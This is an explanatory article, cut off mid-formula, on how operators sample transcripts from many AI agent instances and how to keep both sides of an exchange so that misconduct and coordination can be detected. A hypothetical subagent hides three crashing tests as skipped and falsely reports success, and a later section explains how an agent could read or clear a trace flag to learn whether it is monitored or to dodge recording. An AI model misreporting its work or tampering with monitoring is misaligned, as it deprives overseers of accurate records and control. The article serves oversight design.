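# Capturing both sides of an interaction when sampling logs from many AI instances

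## What each AI instance records of an exchange, and why logs are sampled

Companies that deploy AI models often run many copies of one model at once. Each running copy is an *instance* and has its own context, the text the model works from. An instance that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, is an *agent*. Instances hand work to one another, send messages and read shared files. The software around each instance writes a *transcript*, the full log of its run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. Operators review transcripts to find errors and misuse. Some also look for *coordination*, in which instances adjust their actions to one another toward a common end, whether or not anyone permitted it.

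Keeping and reading every transcript costs money, so many operators keep or read only a sample, which may include one party's log of a conversation but not the other's. An *exchange* is one message or shared item that passes from one instance to one or more others. An operator has a *one-sided record* of an exchange if they kept only one party's log, and a *two-sided record* if they kept both.

### One request, two transcripts

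Suppose a user asks instance A to get a payment service ready for release. A runs the tests and sees a network check fail. It then starts instance B and tells it only to run the payment tests with the network check switched off and report how many pass. Three tests crash, so B marks them as skipped, reruns the rest and replies that all payment tests pass. A tells the user that the service is ready.

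*Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, describes this arrangement and calls B the "subagent". The prompt is the only text A passes to B. B also starts with its own standing instructions, tool definitions and, usually, some project files, but none of A's conversation or tool results. B's intermediate steps stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to A. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of A's conversation so far, so its transcript would include that history.

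For an ordinary subagent, the two transcripts divide the story like this:

| What a reviewer may want to know | A's transcript | B's transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wording of the request | Yes | Yes |
| Why A wanted the network check off | The failed check, and A's reasoning if the operator keeps it | No |
| What B did | Only what B's reply mentions | The crashes, the three skipped tests, the second run |
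| The wording of the reply | Yes, as A received it | Yes, as B wrote it |
| What A did with the reply | The assurance to the user | No |

The text of the exchange appears in both columns, so a one-sided record often contains the messages the instance received as well as those it sent. The operator mainly loses the other party's reasoning and actions, which can still change what a reviewer concludes. A reviewer with only A's transcript sees an agent ask a question and believe the answer. A reviewer with only B's transcript sees an agent obey a slightly odd instruction and then hide three failures, but can't tell whether A had a good reason for the instruction (a test machine with no network access, say) or wanted a clean result to pass on.

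The receiver almost certainly read a message if it was the prompt that started it, but this is less clear among peers. Anthropic also documents "agent teams", whose members have separate contexts, write to each other directly and work from a shared task list. If A posts an item on such a list, A's transcript shows the posting, but only the other members' transcripts show who read it and whether they did so before they acted. B's transcript can also leave out timing that A's would show. Subagents run in the background by default and their reports arrive in a later turn, so A could have told the user that the service was ready before B had answered, and B's transcript would not show this.

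With both transcripts, a reviewer can also check whether the two accounts agree. Small differences can be harmless. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scans a subagent's final message before the parent reads it. It inserts a backslash into text that imitates system tags or conversation turns, and for some patterns it also adds a warning line at the top. A reviewer with both copies can distinguish these edits from a reply that A misreported.

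All of this assumes that the operator records content. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out messages, tool arguments and tool results unless the operator opts in. A default record of one of B's model calls would give the model's name, the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the reason the model stopped, but neither A's request nor B's reply. For operators who have not changed the default, a one-sided record contains much less than the table suggests.

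### Traces and spans

Engineers who run software across many machines dealt with scattered records long before there were AI agents, and their terms are useful here. A *trace* is the record of one request across all the components that handle it. A *span* is one component's part of that record, with a name, start and end times, and any attributes the developer adds. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each span has a *trace identifier*, a number shared by all spans of the same request, and a field for its parent span.

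In the example, the user's request to A opens a trace, and A's work is the root span, the one with no parent. When A starts B, the call carries the trace identifier and the identifier of A's span. B opens a new span under the same trace identifier and names A's span as its parent. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* is named after the practice of passing these fields along with every call or message. In web traffic, the fields usually travel in a header named `traceparent`, which has four parts: a version number, the trace identifier (32 hexadecimal digits), the identifier of the calling span (16 digits) and a set of flags. A storage system can later gather every span with the same trace identifier and use the parent fields to rebuild which instance called which.

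A real run would produce many more than two spans, because OpenTelemetry's conventions define one kind of span for a model call and another for a tool execution. B's transcript would then correspond to a branch of the trace with dozens or hundreds of spans. If A leaves the job in a queue and B picks it up an hour later, B may start its own trace, and the developer can add a *span link*, a field that ties a span in one trace to a span in another. In both cases, something has to carry an identifier from A to B.

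### Why operators keep only a part

The oldest reason for sampling logs is their volume. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Benefit of Hindsight* that tracing adds work at each stage, because the application spends time generating the data, the network carries it, and a central system processes and stores it. They cite figures for Facebook of several megabytes per traced request and about a billion traces a day, or several petabytes daily. Some production systems keep as few as 0.001 percent of their traces. The percentage kept is the *sampling rate*, written *p*, which is the probability that the operator keeps a given record.

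OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* adds that if most requests succeed and resemble one another, a small sample represents them well, and that in a high-volume system 1 percent or less can represent the rest very accurately. The guide suggests that operators consider sampling when a system produces 1,000 or more traces a second. It advises caution when a system produces tens of small traces a second or fewer, or when regulation forbids dropping data. The statistical argument is sound for questions about the whole population, such as how long a typical request takes or what share of requests fail. But finding coordination requires finding particular exchanges, which may be rare, and a 1 percent sample of traces misses about 99 of every 100 of them.

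Logs of model calls can be much larger than the conversations they record because they repeat earlier messages. Each call takes the conversation so far as its input, and under OpenTelemetry's conventions an operator who opts in to content records that input every time. If a run makes *n* calls and each adds *k* tokens to the history, the final transcript has about *nk* tokens, but the recorded inputs total *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. For 200 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the transcript has 400,000 tokens and the recorded inputs have about 40 million. At roughly four bytes a token, the transcript takes up 1.6 megabytes and the recorded inputs 160. An operator can avoid most of this by storing each message once, and the conventions also allow software to truncate or filter what it records.

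Privacy is a separate reason to limit what is logged, and it would remain even if storage were cheaper. Prompts and replies are likely to contain personal data, and OpenTelemetry cites regulation and the need for different access rules as reasons to leave them out of ordinary monitoring. For production systems, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference to it on the span. Under its conventions, the software should pass content to the upload routine whether or not the sampler keeps the span. An operator can therefore have the full text of every call but only a sample of the spans that link the calls. Unless the upload routine records the trace identifier with the text, both halves of the exchange between A and B may be stored with nothing to connect them.

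Someone then has to read the logs the operator has kept, which for long agent runs can cost far more than storing them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits over six days to investigate an incident with some 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long.

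### The advice to keep everything

Several suppliers of monitoring tools tell their users not to sample agent records at all. Honeycomb's *Avoid Sampling Gen AI Telemetry* argues that AI records are usually a small share of monitoring data and cannot grow without limit, because the customer has already paid a model provider for every recorded call. Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* makes a similar price comparison and warns that sampling at 10 percent hides 90 percent of agent failures. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* argues that a dropped trace may have been the only record of why an agent acted as it did, because the same prompt rarely produces the same output twice.

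Honeycomb and Sentry sell the service that they advise customers to use more of, and the MLflow article closes by promoting MLflow's own tracing. Their reasoning still mostly holds at low volume. A shop whose website makes an occasional model call among thousands of ordinary requests can keep every model call without adding much to its logs. The premise that model calls are a "small share" of traffic fails for a company whose main business is running agents. The price comparison holds up better, because providers also charge for the repeated input in each call, though often at a discount. Sentry acknowledges that full capture may not be feasible at some scales, and suggests metrics and short structured logs for every call as a supplement. Those would show that B made a model call and how long it took, but little about what A had asked.

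Operators that can afford to store everything tend to sample what they review instead. Much of this review is done by LLM judges, which are language models instructed to grade or flag transcripts. MLflow's *Automatic Evaluation* lets users set the percentage of traces that a judge reads, and suggests lower rates in production if costs require it. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring* recommends 100 percent for safety and security checks but 5 to 20 percent for expensive judges. In an example from the monitoring company Fiddler, a rule that sends 10 percent of traces to a judge cuts the judge's calls by about 90 percent, while the system still stores every trace.

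A single pass by one judge over the 400,000-token run above would cost little compared with the run itself. The cost rises if the operator uses several judges, if a judge has to compare transcripts, or if people check what the judges flag. Traces can also go unjudged for reasons other than cost. By default, MLflow treats a trace as ready for evaluation five minutes after it starts and can skip one that is still in progress, so an operator with long agent runs has to lengthen that wait. A newly created judge evaluates traces from the past hour at most.

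Full storage still lets a reviewer fetch A's transcript after a judge flags B's, provided that some identifier connects them. If the operator sampled at storage, A's transcript may no longer exist, and no review setting can recover it.

### Messages, transcripts and traces

"We sample 10 percent" can describe quite different practices, depending on what the 10 percent is a percentage of. An operator who samples single messages might keep A's instruction to B but not the failed check that came before it or the crashes that came after. Sampling single messages takes few resources and spreads the sample over many conversations, but it suits a search for forbidden phrases better than a search for joint plans.

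An operator who samples whole transcripts might keep all of B's transcript and none of A's. The operator would then have a detailed record of B, including everything A sent to B.

Sampling whole traces either keeps both A's and B's work on the user's request or drops both. Zhang and colleagues call this property *trace coherence*, and they hold that a fragment of a trace has limited value for diagnosis because it loses the end-to-end view that made the trace useful. This is less true of AI transcripts, which contain the text of the messages received, than of single spans from a web service, which seldom explain as much. Coherence also has a drawback. In Sentry's system, the sampler decides at the root span, so if it drops A's root span, it also drops every model call, tool execution and handoff beneath it.

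A trace can also be part of a larger unit. MLflow calls a conversation of several turns a *session*, and one session can contain many traces. An agent that serves one user all afternoon may appear in dozens of traces, so a sampler that keeps whole traces could keep the agent's exchange with B at two o'clock and drop the one at three. The choice of unit also matters at review. Fiddler's sampler applies one decision to all the spans in a trace, so a judge scores the trace as a unit. By contrast, a judge that reads one transcript at a time sees only one side of the exchange, even when the operator has stored both.

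## How rarely independent sampling keeps both sides

In *independent sampling*, the operator makes a separate random draw for each transcript, so keeping instance A's transcript doesn't affect the chance of keeping instance B's. If the operator keeps 1 percent of all transcripts, the chance of keeping both A's and B's is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

### Two parties

For any sampling rate *p*, the operator keeps both logs of an exchange with probability *p*² and neither with probability (1 − *p*)². The probability of keeping exactly one is 2*p*(1 − *p*), because either party's log could be the one that stays. Here is what the operator can expect from one million exchanges:

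| Sampling rate | Two-sided records | One-sided records | No record | Two-sided share of recorded exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,998 | 998,001 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 19,800 | 980,100 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 180,000 | 810,000 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 250,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 33% |
| 70.7% | 500,000 | 414,000 | 86,000 | 55% |
| 90% | 810,000 | 180,000 | 10,000 | 82% |

At a 1 percent sampling rate, only about one recorded exchange in 200 has both sides. For any single kept transcript, the probability that the other party's transcript was also kept is *p*, or one in 100. This figure is higher because a complete pair counts as one exchange but two transcripts.

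To keep both sides of half of all exchanges, the operator would need a sampling rate of about 71 percent, the square root of one half. Keeping both sides of nine exchanges in ten would require a rate of about 95 percent, which would save almost no storage. Because the share of exchanges with both sides kept is the square of the sampling rate, raising the rate from 1 percent to 10 percent takes ten times the storage and yields a hundred times as many two-sided records, but they still cover only one exchange in 100.

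The same problem arises in database *joins*, which match rows in two tables by a shared value such as a customer number. *Joins on Samples* (Huang, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) explains that independently keeping a random fraction *p* of each table's rows preserves only *p*² of the original matches. It also proves that no sampling scheme with rate *p* can guarantee more than a fraction *p* of the matches for every pair of tables. Independent sampling therefore falls short of the best possible result by a factor of 1/*p*, which is 100 at a 1 percent rate. Basing the sampling decisions for both tables on a shared random value can close this gap.

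### Unequal rates and larger groups

If the operator keeps A's log at one rate and B's at another, the chance of keeping both is the product of the two rates. For example, if an operator keeps every log from the agents that hand out work but 1 percent of the logs from their subagents, it has both sides of 1 percent of the exchanges between them.

The product rule also affects how to divide a fixed sampling budget between the two sides. Suppose there are equally many transcripts of A's kind and B's kind, but B's are ten times as large. Keeping 1 percent of each uses as much of the budget as keeping 5.5 percent of A's kind and 0.55 percent of B's, but the second option yields about three times as many two-sided records. The yield is highest when each side gets half of the budget, unless that would require keeping more than 100 percent of one side.

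If an operator samples the logs of *k* agents independently, each at rate *p*, it keeps all of them with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At a 10 percent rate, that is one in 1,000 for three agents and one in 100,000 for five. To have a 50 percent chance of keeping every log, the operator would need to sample at 79 percent for three agents, 87 percent for five and 93 percent for ten.

Complete records are even rarer if the operator samples spans instead of transcripts, because one request can produce many spans. With 100 spans sampled independently, even a 99 percent rate captures the whole trace only 37 percent of the time. Ertl (2021), in *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*, therefore rejects sampling a trace's spans independently when the aim is to record whole traces. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* goes further and calls the resulting traces unusable, which overstates the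 loss for AI transcripts.

Keeping whole traces solves the problem within a request, but not between requests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request that waits too long in a queue. Another request ahead of it may be the cause, so a developer would want the traces of every request that shared the queue. If the tracing system samples each request independently, they write, it has a "vanishing probability" of holding them all. For 20 requests sampled at 1 percent, the probability is 10<sup>−40</sup>. The same problem arises when agents work on separate requests but coordinate through a shared file or task list, because a sampler could keep one agent's full trace and lose the others'.

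A reviewer may not need the whole group's logs, though. With ten agents and a 10 percent sampling rate, the operator has a 26 percent chance of keeping at least two logs and a one in ten billion chance of keeping all ten. At a 1 percent rate, the chance of keeping at least two is only 0.4 percent. Two logs may be enough to show that some of the agents worked together, but the log of the agent that proposed the plan could easily be missing.

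### Sampling messages or whole transcripts

Now suppose A and B exchange 200 messages, and each party's log contains a copy of every message, so there are 400 copies in all. The operator could draw each copy separately at 1 percent, or draw the two transcripts. The expected number of two-sided records is the same, at 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02, but the outcomes look very different:

| For one pair with 200 messages, at 1% | Separate draw for each copy | Separate draw for each transcript |
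| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected two-sided records | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of at least one two-sided record | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two-sided records if there are any | Almost always one | All 200 |
| Chance of any record of the pair | 98% | 2% |
| Usual content of that record | About four isolated messages | One party's full log |

Across 10,000 such pairs, sampling by message would give about 200 two-sided records, nearly all from different pairs. Sampling by transcript would give one complete pair on average, with a 37 percent chance of none.

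Most of the large apparent advantage of sampling by message is illusory, because single messages leave out the reasoning and actions that make a second transcript useful. The one complete pair is usually more useful than the 200 scattered matches.

Sampling by message is better at finding out who talks to whom. Bliss, Danforth and Dodds (2014), in *Estimation of global network statistics from incomplete data*, consider networks in which a connection between two people can carry many messages. If a sampler keeps each message with probability *q*, it detects a connection that carried *w* messages with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*w*</sup>. If it keeps 1 percent of messages and each message is stored once, it has an 87 percent chance of detecting a pair that exchanged 200 messages and a 2 percent chance of detecting a pair that exchanged two. The method therefore misses most pairs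 that exchange only a few messages, which is a weakness if agents can agree on something in a single message.

Even a much higher sampling rate leaves gaps. *Twitter reciprocal reply networks exhibit assortativity with respect to happiness* (2011) used an estimated 38 percent of all tweets over several months. Some users may have appeared unconnected, or connected only by a longer path, because the tweets linking them were missing.

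### Two ways to sample a network

Statisticians have studied this kind of loss since at least the late 1960s, under the name *network sampling*. In their terms, each instance is a *node*, and a *link* joins two instances that communicate. Suppose a researcher picks each node independently with probability *p*. Keeping only the links with both ends in the sample gives an *induced subgraph*, and each link survives with probability *p*². Keeping every link of each chosen node is called *star sampling*, or ego-centric or neighbourhood sampling, and each link survives with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is just under 2*p* when *p* is small.

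Sakamoto and Shimizu (2025), in *Design-Based and Network Sampling-Based Uncertainties in Network Experiments*, use surveys to explain the difference between an induced subgraph and a star sample. Researchers get an induced subgraph if they ask people to pick out their friends from a list of the other participants, and a star sample if they let people name friends from the whole population.

A random sample of transcripts can serve as a star sample or an induced subgraph, depending on the question. Each transcript identifies all of that instance's contacts, provided the log names them. To study who communicated with whom, the operator can therefore use a 1 percent sample as a star sample, which captures about 2 percent of the links. To study what both parties were doing, the operator can use only the links for which both transcripts were sampled. These links form the induced subgraph and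 make up 0.01 percent of the total.

The standard treatment of both methods starts from the *joint inclusion probability*, the probability that two given units both enter the sample. Mateos (2020), in *Sampling and Estimation in Network Graphs*, a set of lecture slides, explains how to use it. For independent draws it is the product of the two separate probabilities, so under induced sampling each observed link stands for 1/*p*² links in the full network. With 100 two-sided records at 1 percent, the estimate is 100 × 10,000, or one million exchanges. The slides also give the variance of this estimate, a result from 1977 by the statistician Ove Frank. It can be written as

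(1/*p* − 1) Σ*d*<sub>*i*</sub>² + (1/*p* − 1)² *N*,

where *N* is the true number of links and *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *degree* of node *i*, the number of links it has. If every instance takes part in just one exchange, the standard error is about 100,000, or 10 percent of the total. If the operator counts all 19,900 recorded exchanges instead, one-sided ones included, it falls to about 0.7 percent. The first term of the formula grows when a few busy instances account for many of the links, because the loss of one log then removes many links at once.

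Mateos also shows how far off the uncorrected numbers can be in a network of 5,151 yeast proteins, where each protein interacts with about 12.1 others on average. A star sample of 1,500 proteins gives the right average. An induced sample of the same size gives 3.5, because most of each protein's partners are outside the sample. Multiplying by 5,151/1,500 corrects this. An operator who sampled at 1 percent and counted only contacts for which they had both logs would have to multiply the average by about 100. A sampled agent with 12 contacts would appear to have none about nine times out of ten.

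It is fairly easy to correct the average number of contacts but harder to correct their distribution. Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer (2013), in *Estimating network degree distributions under sampling*, study how to recover the share of nodes with each number of links. For a star sample, they simply divide the observed counts by the sampling rate *p*. For an induced sample, the simple correction can magnify random errors by a factor of up to *p*<sup>−*M*</sup>, where *M* is the largest degree in the network. With a 10 percent sampling rate and a largest degree of 100, that upper limit is 10<sup>100</sup>. Their smoothed estimator does much better, but an operator who wants to know whether a few agents are at the centre of the traffic should also use one-sided records.

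*Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling* (Klusowski and Wu, 2018) compares the sampling rates that induced and star samples need to estimate the number of links *m* with a relative error *ε*, in a network whose largest degree is *d*. An induced sample needs a rate on the order of the larger of 1/(*ε*√*m*) and *d*/(*mε*²), while a star sample needs only the smaller of the two. For a million links, at most ten links per node and an error of 10 percent, the rates are about 1 percent for an induced sample and 0.1 percent for a star sample, ignoring constant factors. In networks where some nodes have very many links, the paper's best estimator gives a negative weight to links with both ends in the sample, which offsets the correlation between links that share a node.

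Counting is therefore a poor reason to collect two-sided records, though no statistical correction can restore the content of a missing log.

A third method is to draw links at random and keep the nodes at both ends, as when someone builds a network from a sample of telephone calls. Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer call this *incident subgraph sampling*. (*Class 22*, a set of course notes on network sampling, uses the term for star sampling instead.) An operator using this method would draw 1 percent of exchanges and keep both parties' transcripts for each. At least 1 percent of exchanges would then have a two-sided record, compared with 0.01 percent under independent sampling.

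A 1 percent sample of exchanges could require the operator to keep most of the longest transcripts, because the operator has an 87 percent chance of drawing at least one exchange from an agent that has 200. The operator also has to know who the parties are and still have both logs when drawing the sample.

### One sender, many readers

An item on a shared task list can have dozens of readers, and a reviewer may be satisfied with the sender's log and any one reader's. Suppose *r* agents read the item. The operator keeps the sender's log with probability *p*. All *r* readers' logs are missing with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>, so the chance of having the sender and at least one reader is

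*p*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>).

For one reader this reduces to *p*². At a 1 percent sampling rate, it rises quickly:

| Readers | Sender's log and at least one reader's | At least one reader's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Over 99.99% |

Huang and colleagues describe the same effect in databases. If a row from one table is already in the joined sample, each further match for that row appears with probability *p* rather than *p*², because only the matching row still has to be sampled. Similarly, once the operator has sampled the sender's log, each reader's log is another chance of a match.

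More readers can raise the chance of keeping both sides only as far as *p*, because the sender's log must also be kept. They also help only a reviewer who starts from the sender's log. With 100 readers, that reviewer will find at least one reader's log 63 percent of the time, while a reviewer who starts from a reader's log still has a 1 percent chance of finding the sender's. The text of a widely read message will probably survive in some reader's transcript, but the reason for writing it will probably be lost.

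An operator could capture both sides more often by keeping a larger share of the logs from agents that post. Keeping all of those logs would raise the chance in the example from 0.63 percent to 63 percent. This is practical when a few agents post and many read, but when every agent does both, it means keeping every log.

The number *r* includes only agents that read the item and whose logs would show it, not agents that had access to the list but never opened it. The formula does not apply when a reviewer needs the whole audience. The operator must then keep all *r* + 1 logs, which again has probability *p*<sup>*r*+1</sup>.

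### When the draws are not quite independent

Real samplers often depart from these assumptions. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, built complete streams of tweets to measure what Twitter's sampling left out. They found that uniform random sampling was a good approximation for the number of tweets per user. But the sampling rate changed over the day, and at the millisecond scale it depended heavily on how Twitter had built the sampler. Networks built from the sample differed significantly in structure from those built from the complete streams, and some parts were more likely to remain than others.

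Even a weak link between two decisions matters at low rates. If *ρ* is the correlation between the decision on A's log and the decision on B's, the operator keeps both with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

At a 1 percent sampling rate, a correlation of 0.01 between keeping A's record and keeping B's raises the number of two-sided records per million exchanges from 100 to 199, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 1,090. Such a correlation might arise by accident, for example if the sampler keeps everything from a randomly chosen minute and A and B both finish within it.

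The correlation can also be negative. It is slightly negative when an operator keeps a fixed number of transcripts, because each one kept leaves less room for the others. Keeping exactly 100 of 10,000 transcripts lowers the chance of keeping a given pair only from 0.01 to 0.0099 percent, according to a formula in *Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson* (2025). A rule that keeps one transcript per job, to avoid near-duplicates, is far worse, because the operator will never have both sides if A and B worked on the same job.

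## Head-based sampling, which decides at the start

In *head-based sampling*, the software that first receives a request immediately decides whether to keep the trace, and every instance that later works on the request follows that decision. Both sides of an interaction are therefore kept or dropped together. In the formula above, this makes the correlation *ρ* equal to 1, so the chance of keeping both records is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

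### One draw for the whole request

Suppose the operator samples at 1 percent and a user asks A to get the payment service ready for release, as in the earlier example. The process has five steps:

1. A's tracing software finds no trace identifier on the request, so it creates one and draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below 0.01, the software sets a *sampled flag* to 1 and records A's work. Otherwise it sets the flag to 0 and records nothing.
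3. When A starts B, A's software sends the flag along with the trace identifier.
4. B's software reads the flag and makes no draw of its own. It records B's work if the flag is 1 and nothing if the flag is 0.
5. If B starts another instance, B's software passes on the same flag.

The last of the four parts of a `traceparent` header contains the flag and is `01` for a sampled request and `00` for an unsampled one.

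OpenTelemetry's Python library calls this method "parent-based" sampling. When the software opens a new span, the sampler checks whether the span has a parent. If not, it applies the operator's rate. If so, it normally copies the parent's decision, so the rate applies only once per trace.

With head-based sampling at a 1 percent rate, the operator expects 10,000 two-sided records and no one-sided ones from one million exchanges. Independent sampling would give 100 two-sided records and 19,800 one-sided ones. Both methods store about 20,000 transcripts, but head-based sampling covers 10,000 exchanges instead of 19,900. For five agents working on one request, the chance of keeping all five logs rises from one in ten billion to one in 100. Huang and colleagues' limit for joins shows that no method with the same rate could guarantee more.

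The flag was designed for spans, so an operator who wants to keep whole transcripts in pairs has to make sure that the software storing them reads the flag too.

The application makes the draw itself because asking a central tracing system before each request would make every request depend on that system's speed and reliability, according to a Packt book on tracing. Deciding early also saves work at every later stage, because components generate trace data only if the flag is set.

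### From Dapper to Jaeger

Head-based sampling spread from Dapper, Google's internal tracing system. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system after more than two years in production. The first production version used the same sampling rate across all of Google, keeping about one trace in 1,024. A single decision to keep or drop a trace covered every machine involved in a web search, which could be thousands.

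Google sampled mainly to avoid slowing its services. In a test on a web search cluster, tracing every request raised average latency by 16.3 percent and cut throughput by about 1.5 percent. Tracing one request in 16 raised latency by 2.1 percent, which was within experimental error. Slowdown matters much less for AI agents, because Dapper took about 200 nanoseconds to create and close a span, and a model call can take several seconds. Operators of agents have more reason to worry about storage and review. Storage was a problem for Google too, since even its sampled traces came to more than a terabyte a day.

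A uniform sampling rate could miss important events in quiet services, so Sigelman and colleagues were replacing it with a target number of traces per unit of time, which would raise the rate automatically when traffic was low. Dapper stored the rate with each trace, which let analysts weight their counts correctly.

Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, adopted the same approach. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it sampled 0.1 percent of traces by default. They cite the papers on Google's and Facebook's systems for the 0.001 percent mentioned earlier, but Sigelman and colleagues give 0.01 percent for Google's high-traffic services.

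Jaeger's default sampling rate of 0.1 percent applies less widely than it used to. In older versions, an application fetched its rate from Jaeger unless the developer chose another method, so many applications would have used 0.1 percent without anyone choosing it. According to the documentation for version 2.20, from July 2026, the OpenTelemetry libraries handle ordinary head-based sampling. The default now applies only to applications that still fetch their rate from Jaeger, and only if the operator has configured nothing there.

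OpenTelemetry's Python library, by contrast, keeps every trace by default unless a parent's flag is 0, so operators who never change this setting don't lose records to sampling. But many do set a rate, and *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) still describes a fixed rate such as 5 percent, applied when the request begins, as a common approach.

### What the first draw cannot know

The sampler decides whether to record a run before A has run any tests, so it cannot favour runs in which something goes wrong. Packt's book gives the example of a service in which one request in a thousand is abnormally slow. If the operator also samples one request in a thousand, only one request in a million is both slow and recorded.

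A web service with 100 million requests a day would still record about 100 slow ones each day. Suppose an operator has 50,000 agent runs a day, and one in a thousand has a problem such as a subagent hiding failed tests. About 50 runs a day would have the problem, and the operator would record one of these every 20 days on average. That record would include both A's and B's work, but the operator would have no record of the other 999 cases from those 20 days.

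Sigelman and colleagues argue that low sampling rates do little harm on busy services, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. This is a good argument when the problem is a slow database, but a much weaker one when it is a plan that two agents make once, in one conversation. They also write that a service with dozens of requests a second can trace them all. By that standard, a system with 50,000 runs a day could trace every run, since that is less than one a second. But a Dapper span averaged 426 bytes, while the transcript of a long agent run can take up megabytes.

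Operators can base the sampling decision on anything they know when the request arrives. Jaeger, for example, lets them set a different sampling rate for each service and each type of request. An operator could keep every run in which an agent has command-line access and 1 percent of the rest. This helps if operators can recognise the dangerous runs in advance, but OpenTelemetry warns that head-based sampling alone cannot ensure that they keep every trace with an error.

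Turning on recording when a problem appears doesn't solve this either, because the events that led to the problem were not recorded. Suppose B reports something suspicious halfway through a run whose flag is 0. The operator could record the rest of the run but could not recover A's original instruction. Methods that decide after the outcome is known avoid this, but they use more resources.

### How the pair comes apart again

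Head-based sampling keeps both records only if the flag reaches B and B's software follows it. The W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard that defines `traceparent`, requires software that receives the header to pass it on. It treats the flags as recommendations, however, because the caller may be abusing the flag or have a bug, or the receiving service may be too busy to record everything the caller has marked.

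**The flag gets lost.** Dapper followed most requests automatically because nearly all of Google's programs used the same communication library. But 73 applications needed manual work to pass the trace along, and a few others used libraries that Dapper did not support. The same gap can occur when one agent calls another. According to GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support*, the developer kit for its Copilot agent passes trace context automatically in Python, Go and .NET, but in Node.js the developer has to supply a function that does it. If A is part of a Node.js application without that function, B's software receives no sampling decision from A and makes its own.

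Sometimes the identifier arrives with the wrong flag. The W3C standard lets each component change the flag when it adds its own span identifier. It also advises a component that starts a trace but postpones its sampling decision to send 0 by default. If A's software works this way and B's follows the flag, B's software records nothing for that trace, so B's record will be missing even if the operator later decides to keep A's.

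**B's software starts a new trace.** This can be a sensible precaution, because an attacker could mark every request to a public service as sampled, which would overload the service or run up its monitoring bill. If a company's purchasing agent asks a supplier's sales agent for a quote, the supplier has little reason to trust the buyer's flag. The standard also allows services to restart traces to protect privacy, though it recommends doing so sparingly.

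A trace can also restart within one company. In Anthropic's developer kit for agents, a subagent's model calls and tool use appear inside the parent's trace, so the whole chain of delegation shares one identifier. If agent A starts Claude Code from the command line in non-interactive mode, the new instance can join A's trace, but an interactive session doesn't use the incoming trace context and starts its own.

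**B's software applies its own rate.** OpenTelemetry describes a system that samples a website's front end at 100 percent, its storage service at 10 percent and its busy cache at 0.1 percent. Only one trace in 10,000 would be complete if each service drew its own random number, compared with one in 1,000 if all three decisions used the same random value, such as the trace identifier. Similarly, an AI operator might keep every log from a coordinating agent, 10 percent from its coding agents and 0.1 percent from a search agent that handles thousands of small queries.

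B's software might instead follow A's flag but keep only some of the flagged requests. If it keeps one in ten, 90 percent of A's sampled exchanges will lack B's side.

The results differ a great deal. For one million exchanges in which the operator samples A at 1 percent:

| What happens at B | Two-sided records | One-sided records | Shared trace identifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's software follows A's flag | 10,000 | 0 | Yes |
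| B's software follows the flag but keeps one marked request in ten | 1,000 | 9,000 | Yes |
| B's software ignores the flag and draws separately at 1% | 100 | 19,800 | Yes |
| B's software starts a new trace and samples it at 1% | 100 | 19,800 | No |
| B's software starts a new trace and keeps everything | 10,000 | 990,000 | No |
| The flag reaches B as 0 every time | 0 | 10,000 | Only A has a record |

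When B's software starts a new trace and keeps everything, the operator still has both sides of 10,000 exchanges. But the two records of each exchange have different trace identifiers, so a reviewer has to match them another way, such as by a span link or the text of the messages.

**The operator can still lose one side of an interaction after both instances follow the flag.** Claude Code sends its spans in batches, every five seconds by default, and loses any unsent spans if something kills the process. If the collecting server is unreachable, the agent keeps working and shows no error unless the developer has asked for one. Anthropic's *Monitoring* also says that Claude Code can pass the trace identifier and flag to a command it runs, but does not pass on the address of the collecting server. If A runs a script that starts B, B may therefore receive the flag but not the address to which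 it should send its record.

An agent could also interfere with the flag. With this form of trace propagation enabled, Claude Code gives each shell command the trace context in an environment variable, which the command can read and change. A could therefore print the variable to find out whether the operator had sampled its run, or clear the flag before starting B. The W3C standard's security advice mostly covers outsiders who cause too much recording, but an operator looking for forbidden coordination also has to consider an agent that causes too little. One safeguard is to start B through software that A cannot modify and have that software set the flag.

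## Consistent sampling from a shared trace identifier

In *consistent sampling*, A's software and B's software each decide whether to keep their own record, but both compute the decision from the same random number. B's software therefore doesn't need A's flag. If the two use the same sampling rate, they always reach the same decision. If their rates differ, the one with the higher rate keeps its record of every trace the other keeps, plus some others.

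### One random value and two thresholds

In OpenTelemetry's specification, every trace has a random value *R* of 56 bits. This is normally the last 14 hexadecimal digits of the trace identifier, so B's software receives it with the request. Each party also has a *rejection threshold* *T*, which depends only on its sampling rate *p*:

*T* = (1 − *p*) × 2<sup>56</sup>

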